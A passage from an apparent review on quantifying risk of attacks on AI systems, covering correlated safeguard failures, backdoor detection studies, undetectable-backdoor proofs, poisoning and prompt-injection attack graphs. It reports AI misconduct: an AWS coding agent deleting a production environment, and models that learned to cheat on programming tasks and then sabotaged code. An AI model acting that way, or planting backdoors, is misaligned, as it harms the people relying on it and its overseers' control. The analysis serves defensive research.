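In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly. A majority vote of fifteen models scored only 84.3%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer (87% of the time, on average) and could outvote those that were right. Extra models can still help, though, since for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

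If any single check can block a request, without a majority vote, an attack gets through only when every check misses it. In the Colombian test, all fifteen models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, while the best model alone was wrong on 9.5%. So models with shared errors can still fail together only about one-sixth as often as the best of them fails alone. This improvement is far smaller than multiplying the fifteen error rates would suggest. The drawback of this arrangement is that a harmless request also has to pass every check.

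Exam questions are limited evidence about attacks for two reasons. First, the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* traces some of the strongest agreement among models to flawed questions, where the models had good reason to agree. Very accurate models make few real errors, so faulty keys could account for a larger share of their apparent errors, and perhaps for part of the similarity that Kim and colleagues found among them. Second, an attacker can choose an input to get past several models at once, whereas nobody wrote the exam questions for that purpose. This difference probably works against defenders.

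*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same argument about methods for training and designing AI systems to be safe. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that the same five conditions might defeat all three of the methods that take the fewest resources to use with current models. These three methods all train a model on feedback from people or other models. One of the conditions directly concerns the supply chain. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, and Dung and Mai judged that four of the seven methods would not prevent this.

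Their table records judgements, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. The table also omits the likelihood of each condition, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it. But their practical conclusion is that a safeguard with different weaknesses can be more useful than a better one with the same weaknesses, and this is easy to verify with the two checks above. If the second check is a model that also misses 5% of attacks, including half of those the first misses, the combined miss rate is 2.5%. If it is a cruder control that misses 20% of attacks, but independently of the first check, the combined rate is 1%. A rule that stops an assistant from contacting unknown addresses could plausibly be such a control, because it doesn't depend on any model's reading of the text.

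Dependence can also favour the defender. For example, adversarial training and a query limit together left less than a third of the risk that Yamaguchi and Aoki's separate results implied. Multiplying the chances can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

### A chain estimate seven times lower than the test result

Whole attack chains raise the same problem, and in one published case a multiplied estimate can be compared with a test of the complete attack. The case comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common limits for dangerous capabilities in AI models. It takes the chances for each stage from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Both studies concern attacks that people carry out with AI against ordinary computer networks, not attacks on models.

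| Stage | Chance of success, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 |
| Execution | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 |
| Collection | 0.90 |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 |
| Impact | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.084 |

The other estimate came from a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, a success rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues describe the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity and the sevenfold difference between them as an open question. They used 0.60 to calculate harm and kept the product only as an illustration.

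The gap is probably real, but ten runs are too few to measure its size precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is about 26% to 88%, well above the multiplied figure of 8.4%. An earlier evaluation of the same model recorded 3 successes in 10, and its interval of roughly 7% to 65% just includes 8.4%.

Dependence between stages could explain part of it. If half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of seven stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 50% of the time, the average success rate at each stage is 70%. Multiplying the seven averages gives 8%. But few unskilled attackers reach the later stages, and the true rate for the whole chain is 24%, almost all of it from the skilled half.

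However strongly the stages depend on one another, a chain cannot succeed more often than its least likely stage, which here is execution at 0.50. If the true rate for the complete attack is 0.60, dependence alone can't explain it, and at least one of the stage values must be too low for this model.

The two figures probably differ for several reasons. The stage values describe ransomware attacks on small businesses, while the simulation involved taking over a company network, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the two have different bottlenecks. The simulation also fixed the way into the network in advance, and leaving out the initial-access stage for that reason would raise the product from 0.084 to about 0.14. If the borrowed values describe criminals without AI, that would lower the product further. The 0.60 comes from a simulation, so it may be a poor guide to actual crime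 against real companies.

Small errors matter in a long chain when they are all in the same direction. Reconnaissance always succeeds in this model, which leaves seven uncertain stages with a typical value (the geometric mean) of 70%. Raising that to 93% would increase the product, the chance that the whole attack works, from about 0.08 to 0.60. An expert might consider either value reasonable for "usually succeeds". Anterola and colleagues tried a range of values for the two stages that seemed most important in the simulation, and the product moved only between about 0.05 and 0.12. Varying a few inputs around their central values would not have revealed the sevenfold difference that comes from raising all seven.

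This applies equally to attacks on models, because the arithmetic is the same. An analyst estimating the chance of a successful poisoning might multiply the chances that the examples enter the data, that they pass the filter, that the model learns the behaviour from them, and that the behaviour survives later training. Each figure would probably come from a different study of a different model, like the stage values borrowed from ransomware. The steps may also be more closely connected than those of a network intrusion, since one model's response to one piece of text can determine whether several of them succeed.

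### When multiplication is justified

Multiplying the chances of separate steps gives an exact result for any number of steps, independent or not, if the figure for each step is its chance of success given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Anterola and colleagues define their stages this way, so their formula is correct, and any error comes from the numbers they put into it. They also write that they neglected correlation between stages. Properly measured conditional probabilities would already include that correlation, but probabilities borrowed from another kind of attack and averaged over attackers of different ability may not.

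To get suitable numbers for one of their nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate how likely each step was to succeed, given that the previous one had succeeded. The experts also had to assume a particular level of AI ability, measured by the hardest benchmark task that the AI could complete. This deals with one important common cause, since a more capable AI may help at every stage. The estimates are still hard to make. To judge the chance of getting stolen files out of a network, an expert has to picture the kind of intruder who has already collected them, rather than a typical one.

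The team considered attack trees but decided against them because a tree for one network would not represent others, data at that level of detail are scarce, and a full tree would need more estimates than experts could supply. They used the broader ATT&CK tactics instead, which hides some of the dependence inside a single number. An intruder may move between machines many times during one attack, and the later moves become easier once the first has worked, but the experts had to give one probability for all of them. The model also treats each step as either a success or a failure. An intruder who gets in but leaves identifiable traces counts as having succeeded, although those traces may make a later step more likely to fail. Anterola and colleagues, by contrast, recommend an attack tree or similar diagram for a more mature version of their model, to show how one kind of attack feeds into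 another.

With a learned model, testers can sometimes measure the conditional probabilities directly. They can run the second check on only the attacks that the first one missed, or follow one poisoned model through each stage of training, as Zhan and colleagues did. However, the sample can shrink quickly. If the first check misses 50 of 1,000 test attacks, only those 50 can be used to test the second. If the second then misses 25, that result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between about 35% and 65%, and only 25 attacks are left to test a third check.

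Even rough estimates for each stage can help a defender decide which stage to strengthen, which a result of 6 out of 10 from a test of the whole attack does not. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing a number for every step lets experts find exactly where they disagree. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues declined to calculate a risk and used the list of stages to identify what nobody had measured. The mismatch in their network example also helped by showing that some stage values did not fit the attack.

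A defender who cannot yet measure how much the checks' errors depend on each other can report a range. If two checks each miss 5% of attacks and tend to miss the same ones, the share that gets past both is between 0.25%, if the errors are independent, and 5%, if they are identical. An operator who can tolerate 5% can rely on the checks without further testing, but one who needs 0.25% has to test them together, because separate tests don't measure how often both checks miss the same attack.

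## Can a harmful behaviour be traced back to a step or an attacker?

Hutchins and colleagues' rule is that detecting an intrusion at a late stage shows the earlier stages succeeded. This is sound for an ordinary intrusion. A remote-access program that contacts an outside server must have reached the machine somehow, and investigators can often trace its files and connections back to an email or a stolen password.

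Suppose an AI assistant sends customer records to an address nobody recognises. It may have read a prompt injection that morning, someone may have poisoned its training data a year earlier or replaced its weights the week before, or it may have made a mistake. Detecting the behaviour this late shows that something went wrong, but not at which step or whether anyone attacked the system.

### Indicators of a learned behaviour

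File hashes and network addresses, the kill chain's usual indicators, still help identify a tampered package or a known bad model file. But further training changes a model's weights, and therefore the file's hash, while a backdoor may survive. Two developers who train on the same poisoned data also produce different files with the same backdoor, and a list of bad hashes would not connect them.

The trigger may not be a better indicator, even though the attacker has to use it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Some triggers are styles of writing rather than fixed phrases. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the attacker can then produce a new example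 for every one the defender blocks.

Defenders could look for suspicious behaviour instead. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. The specialists thought an agent's output was the most reliable sign, especially when the agent did far more than its task required, and had little confidence in timing as a sign.

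Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested behavioural detection on 1,198 records of agents at work, half of them compromised. Detectors trained on one language model were right 92.7% of the time on that model but 49.2% of the time on five others, which is no better than guessing. Timing was again the least stable evidence. A detector trained on all six models, with the model's identity as an input, reached 90.6%. Sanna simulated the backdoors with malicious examples in the prompt and altered tools, so the figures may not hold for backdoors in the weights. The results suggest that a pattern learned from one compromised agent is unreliable for detecting another that runs on a different model.

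### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest attempt to find backdoors in model weights was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began work in 2020 on detecting backdoors in finished models, and in 2022 it added the aim of removing them. The programme assumed that a buyer has the model but not its training data.

In the tests Reese and colleagues describe, research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them offline on models the teams had never seen. The testers built 19,264 models for the programme, ranging from tiny classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. About half of the models had backdoors.

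Most detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, usually by training a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably produces the attacker's output. It needs more computation but was arguably more successful.

The testers' main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table shows the best results for trigger inversion in seven of the rounds.

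| Task of the tested models | Date of round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
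| Generating text | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models comes from the smallest test, which had 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that found all six could still miss more than a third of backdoored models in general. One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tried each possible first word and checked whether the model then continued with the same sequence after many unrelated prompts. Its average score across 125 language models was 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. But BAIT looks for a fixed text, and an attacker can make a model produce insecure code or biased advice without one.

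The testers also took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on language models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of under 0.05. The later result matters more for deployed language models because an attacker who can try many times may accept a weak backdoor, but it too rests on a small sample.

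The most important finding for tracing an attack is that clean models can contain what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. If a classifier's training images mostly show cows on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit this shortcut just like a planted trigger, and a detector may flag it as one. Such false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A working trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that somebody put it there.

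Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of model and were sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before any critical use, alongside careful data sourcing, checks on where models came from, filtering and continuous monitoring.

### Newer tests on language models

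Detection has improved since the TrojAI rounds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 language models with fixed-output backdoors, without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output varies.

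Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. Even a much lower rate would matter if backdoors are rare. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, with a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The scanner would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Since most flagged models would be clean, a flag would justify investigating a model but not accusing its uploader.

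In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a harder test with about 800 backdoored language models. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no clean copy to compare it with. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, so a defender could easily mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor.

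The researchers got better results simply by trying about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranking them by how often each produced the misbehaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had added the planted trigger to the list, which a real defender cannot do. No method reliably found every backdoor. Some of the backdoored models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating that as a warning sign even when nobody can find the trigger.

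An investigator may have to settle for partial evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), both AI auditors and a detector based on features of the weights could identify directly edited model files without a clean copy to compare them with. The 114 edited files were all variants of three base models, so the test provides little evidence about other models or editing methods.

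A backdoor may be easier to detect when it is triggered. In one TrojAI round, simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity detected triggered behaviour with a median AUC of 0.993, though they needed examples of that behaviour for training. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly in two models. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so even a reliable detector may not identify the mechanism responsible.

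### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not always solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any efficient inspection. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

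The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof covers three settings, each with its own assumption.

| Kind of model | What the inspector may examine | What must be too hard to do efficiently |
|---|---|---|
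| Any classifier | Its answers to inputs of the inspector's choice | Forging a digital signature |
| Random Fourier features, a method that trains on randomly generated features of the data | Everything, including weights and training data | Solving continuous learning with errors (CLWE) |
| A network with one hidden layer of random weights | Everything, including weights and training data | Solving sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) |

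In the first setting, the model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the key holder can produce. An inspector could test inputs for years without finding one. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures, so this guarantee is relatively weak.

The other two settings are more surprising because the inspector sees everything. The trainer uses the right data and follows the right algorithm, but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. In the CLWE version, these numbers contain a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Finding the pattern without knowing the direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other version is based on sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many dimensions.

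Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. They are right that users cannot be certain a model has no backdoor, but their conclusion is much less informative about the attacks that developers of language models are likely to face. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), their results for a fully visible model apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and a pretrained model's weights do not. A later construction covers language models but depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

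The hidden key may give an attacker no advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the CLWE construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well. The paper's own backdoor avoids this weakness and works in deep networks, provided that the first layer is random, stays fixed and compresses n input values to a smaller number m. The trainer can then change any input in a way that barely affects the model's output. No test, however long it runs, can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. These conditions exclude most models in use, but the result shows that the problem extends beyond very simple networks.

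The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training. Kaneko proved something close to the opposite for an outsider who only adds poisoned examples. If the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of those examples, the training procedure can learn the rule from them. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun that procedure and recover the rule. The attacker can't use poisoned examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model would fail to learn it too.

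Kaneko's proof means that after an incident, investigators who have gathered enough triggered inputs may be able to work out the general rule for what triggers the backdoor, which is a far better indicator than one known phrase. The proof does not help a defender discover that a backdoor exists or collect those inputs.

Recent work in cryptography has not undermined the 2022 theorem. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by one of its internal models, including a new attack for quantum computers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers for CIRG, explains that the attack exploits lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that these are secure. CLWE does not rely on the special structure,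 so if anything, the papers support the assumption that CLWE is hard. Sparse PCA is not a lattice problem, and the signature construction can use any secure signature scheme.

Two days later the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to new encryption. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses. It is not yet clear whether those weaknesses are relevant to the theorem. If someone broke one of the theorem's assumptions, inspectors could detect the corresponding backdoors, but the break would also harm many other systems that rely on that assumption.

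### Misbehaviour without an intruder

Investigators who reason back from a harmful action can also infer an attack when there was none. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Anyone who saw only the deletion might reasonably have suspected sabotage.

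Training can produce more persistent misbehaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with security flaws and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

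As a control, the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause. A reviewer who compared only the code in the two datasets would have found no difference.

The persona study offers an explanation. It identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were present before fine-tuning and affected the model's general character. Suppressing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If this explanation is right, the training data activated directions the model already had, and an investigator would find no examples that taught it to be hostile.

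Learning to cheat can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks with reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, although nobody had trained it to do either.

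Researchers disagree about how common such effects are. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but notes disagreement about its cause and how to measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the very large ones. Even in an affected model, some questions bring it out more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would do so by using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

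An attacker could exploit the effect by slipping insecure code into a dataset, and a careless contractor could cause it unintentionally by supplying insecure code. The resulting models might behave identically. If a team assumed that an intruder was responsible, it would search its network for a break-in and might leave the dataset in place for the next training run.

### What records can establish

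Training records can provide evidence beyond a model's behaviour and weights. If a developer has logged the data for each training run, who supplied it and which base model the run started from, it can find out who changed what without interpreting the weights. PyPI's attestations helped investigators of the Ultralytics attack in the same way.

Records also make the weights easier to examine. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when the tested models were fine-tuned from a single known source, because a detector could concentrate on what had changed. Copies of a model saved during a training run can show when a behaviour appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports experiments in which models learned their task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. If a behaviour grows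 gradually during a logged run, and every file matches its record, a break-in between runs is unlikely to be the cause.

The strongest test is to repeat the training run without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This can be very expensive for a large model. One repetition may not be enough, since poisoning experiments near the threshold gave very different results when only the random seed changed.

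Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest trainer would pass an audit of the data and the algorithm, because both are genuine. An audit would also need records of where the random numbers came from. The client could supply them and have the trainer prove that it used them, but the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. This approach also works only if the client can specify the whole training procedure, and many clients hire a trainer because they can't.

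A hidden pattern in a model can serve as a record of who trained it. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, an honest trainer could plant the secret and later reveal it as proof. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs, and nobody without the secret could efficiently forge it. For now, this works only in the restricted class of networks their theorem covers.

Even complete records identify only an account, a file or a training run, and the account may have been stolen. The records rarely show what the person using it intended. A contractor who supplied a dataset of insecure code might be a saboteur or a poor programmer, but the developer can remove the dataset and retrain the model without first deciding which.

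## What has been proposed to mend or supplement the methods?

Most published proposals change one assumption of attack trees or kill chains and keep the rest. Researchers have tried only some of these proposals on machine-learning systems.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how an intruder could move through a particular system, where each privilege gained makes further steps possible. Software can generate the graph from facts about the system, such as which machines can reach a database, and from general rules about attacks. A rule works like an AND node because all its preconditions must hold, while a privilege works like an OR node because any rule that leads to it is enough. Generating the graph this way saves the analyst from having to think of every route, although someone still has to come up with all the rules.

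In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), Bitton, Maman and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source attack-graph generator, to machine learning. They added facts, such as which data a model trains on, and rules for attacks on models. One rule for data poisoning has ten preconditions, including that the attacker can write to the training data and that the developer keeps retraining the model.

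Eight experts compared attributes of attacks in pairs to rate the attacks' severity. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker needs write access to the training data, which the experts considered hard to get. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues put the cost of controlling 0.01% of a large image dataset at $60. The experts' low rating for poisoning therefore suits a company's private data better than data collected from the web.

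Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a simplified network with eight components, where it found two ways to make a model misclassify inputs. One attacks the finished model directly. The other breaks into a web server, then a database, and poisons the training data there. Their risk scores multiply the likelihood of each step by the impact:

Direct attack: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

Poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

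The likelihoods 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 are constants that an older version of CVSS uses for low, medium and high complexity, not measured frequencies. For attacks on models, the paper's formula gives 0.35 to the best-performing attacks and 0.71 to the worst, while its example does the reverse. The example makes more sense, but applying the formula as printed would raise the poisoning score to about 0.20, level with the other route.

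The same university produced a successor, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), for applications built from several language-model agents. It adds a database of 44 known weaknesses, each tied to a model version and, where available, a published attack success rate. This lets an analyst distinguish a vulnerable model from a robust one, which CVSS scores do not allow. However, none of the database's 12 fields records the number of attempts, and most of the published attacks it could draw on were tested on models outside any application.

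Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on a trip planner and an email responder. In the trip planner, a malicious instruction passes through three agents and sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The tool multiplies the risks along this path as if the agents were independent, but all three ran on GPT-4o-mini. If each agent obeys such text 60% of the time, multiplying gives the attack a 22% chance of success. The chance is actually 60% if text that works on one agent works on all three.

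The rules also treat some defences as all or nothing. In both applications, the first agent counts as vulnerable only if it has no input filter, so adding a filter removes that step from the graph, no matter how many attacks the filter misses. The graphs contained every attack the researchers had carried out, but the researchers had written the rules with those attacks in mind, so this doesn't show whether the tool can find others.

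### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network drops the assumption that steps are independent. It is a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those whose probabilities it affects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Kolb and colleagues explain that attack trees are a special case. The table for an AND node gives a probability of 1 when every child has succeeded and 0 otherwise.

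In the earlier example, a hidden flaw made both steps of an attack succeed in 4 systems out of 100. A Bayesian network can include this flaw as a third variable with an arrow to each step. It then gives the correct probability of about 0.044 for the whole attack, instead of 0.01.

The network can also incorporate evidence. Once the first step has succeeded, the probability that the system has the flaw rises from 4% to 40%, and the probability that the second step will succeed rises from 10% to about 44%.

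This requires much more data than a tree does. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows, unless the analyst assumes some simpler pattern. The analyst also has to know about the common cause to draw it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) keeps fragments of fault trees and event trees inside a Bayesian network, so that several branches can depend on one shared factor. Its probabilities come from human experts or a language model used in their place. The language model gave substantially lower estimates than the experts did of how useful an AI would be to attackers if it had mastered one benchmark of hacking puzzles.

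*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers cyberattacks that people carry out with AI. The AI's benchmark performance is the factor shared by the ATT&CK tactics, which are otherwise treated as independent. The researchers justify this partly by assuming that an attack needs every tactic, but Pols's case studies contradict that assumption for the original kill chain.

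*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is a closer match for a learned system. It describes a network for agents that read one another's messages, in which an agent's chance of error depends on which of the agents it has read are wrong. An exact calculation has to sum over every combination of right and wrong answers among those earlier agents. The version in use instead passes on a single risk figure for each agent, so it cannot account for two agents being likely to be wrong together. The model also covers mistakes but not attacks, in which an adversary would look for a message that misleads several agents at once.

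### Uncertain values at the leaves

Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, keep the tree but do not require an exact value at each leaf. A leaf can instead have several possible values, each with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose one step takes either 2 minutes (confidence 0.4) or 3 minutes (1), and the next takes either 5 minutes (1) or 6 minutes (0.6). A total of 8 minutes could come from 2 + 6 or from 3 + 5. Each combination gets the lower confidence of its two parts, so 2 + 6 gets 0.4 and 3 + 5 gets 1. The total of 8 minutes gets the higher of these, which is 1. The possible totals are therefore 7 minutes (0.4), 8 minutes (1) and 9 minutes (0.6). These degrees of confidence are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

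Experts can supply ranges like these more easily than exact figures. But the fast algorithm works only if no two branches share a node. Dang and colleagues use a bank robbery as their example and leave shared steps to future work.

Ranges would suit measurements from small samples, such as Yamaguchi and Aoki's error rates from 50 images. They would help less near the threshold of Boisvert and colleagues' poisoning attack, where 20 extra examples raised the success rate from 1% to 97%. Marking a leaf "1% to 97%" would be correct but almost useless, because the analyst would still need to know how many poisoned examples the attacker can supply.

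The constraint method of Buldas and colleagues can start from data for a node in the middle of the tree. This could suit language models, because testers often know the success rate of a whole attack but not of each part. However, as with the stolen card and PIN, using the product rule to calculate values for the parts would assume that they are independent, and the published case study did not involve a learned model.

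### Accidents and attacks in one diagram

Attack trees normally leave out accidents, but an accident can do the same damage as an attack. Van hamme and colleagues describe a booking assistant that could damage the developer's records either by obeying a malicious email or by writing a faulty command. The same restriction on its access would limit both. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 kinds of model that cover safety and security together, half of which combine attack trees with fault trees.

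The standard example of a conflict between safety and security is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. A measure that looks good in an attack tree may therefore look bad in a fault tree. Only five of the 14 kinds of model can express every type of interaction that Kolb and colleagues considered, including conflicts like this one.

A merged tree still treats its leaves as independent, even when they share a cause. For example, an assistant that tends to act without checking may be more prone to both accidents and prompt injection, but a tree with a leaf for each would treat them as unrelated. The published examples are also small, with at most 24 gates, and none covers a system built around a learned model. The systems studied include an oil pipeline and a tyre-pressure monitor.

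Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, use bowtie diagrams, which also cover what happens after something goes wrong. A bowtie has a harmful event in the middle, a tree of causes on the left and a tree of consequences on the right. Their example is the outage that took all of Facebook's services offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021. A faulty update got past the check that should have stopped it. A security measure then prevented engineers from repairing the servers remotely, so they had to go to the machines in person.

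The diagram includes barriers, which stop a cause from having its effect, so adding an event can prevent a harmful outcome. In an ordinary attack tree, an extra step never makes a successful attack fail. Every event still either happens or does not, and the diagram needs no probabilities. Arnaboldi and Aspinall drew it from published accounts after the outage, so it explains a known failure but isn't evidence that the method would have predicted one.

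### Describing an attack along several dimensions

A kill chain describes an attack by the stages it passes through. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sources published up to July 2026, instead classifies each attack by its mechanism and separately records other properties, including how the attacker delivers the malicious material, where it enters the system, what activates it, and what harm follows. The survey applies this scheme to 284 attacks on AI agents from 98 sources.

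They treat the supply chain mainly as a delivery channel. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. A malicious skill, for example, might contain a program that runs on installation, or only text that the agent later follows as instructions. The survey counts these as different attacks. Both arrive by the same route, but scanning for malicious code could stop the first and would probably miss the second.

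Recording entry and activation separately also shows how far apart they can be.

| Where the material enters | What activates it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a tool | The agent selects or uses the tool | 33 |
| External content, such as a web page | The agent processes it immediately | 28 |
| Skill package or file | Code runs or the software is built | 22 |
| Model weights, adapter or template | A trigger appears | 13 |
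| Skill package or file | Installation, loading or an update | 11 |
| The agent's memory | The agent recalls the entry | 10 |

Malicious material on a web page may take effect seconds after it enters, in the same component. With a backdoor in the weights, months may pass before the trigger appears, and by then the model may be run by a different company from the one that let the material in. A kill chain can put both attacks in the same order but does not show these differences. The separate dimensions also avoid some of the disputes over where prompt injection belongs, since ATLAS and the AI kill chains each place it at a different stage.

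The survey retains some older habits. It keeps a six-stage life cycle as background and puts 51 of the attacks in a class for skills and the supply chain, so it still treats the supply chain partly as a category. Some of the patterns follow from the definitions. For example, all 19 backdoor attacks activate when a trigger appears, because an attack must do so to count as a backdoor.

The scheme needs only published descriptions of attacks, but people must agree on how to read them. Two coders working separately identified 280 and 251 attack records, and only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared on both lists. On the shared records that could be compared, they chose the same main class 79% of the time. They disagreed much more about what counted as a separate attack than about how to classify one. This lends some support to Oliveira and colleagues' suspicion that two analysts would draw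 very different attack trees for the same system.

Truong-Le and colleagues also matched attacks with defences and found 660 pairs that a source had linked. Researchers had tested the defence against the attack in 278 of these pairs, and it gave strong protection in 32. These counts describe the literature, not how often attacks happen. The scheme also provides no way to calculate the probability of an attack or choose the cheapest defence, which were the main reasons for putting numbers on an attack tree.

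### Starting from unsafe control

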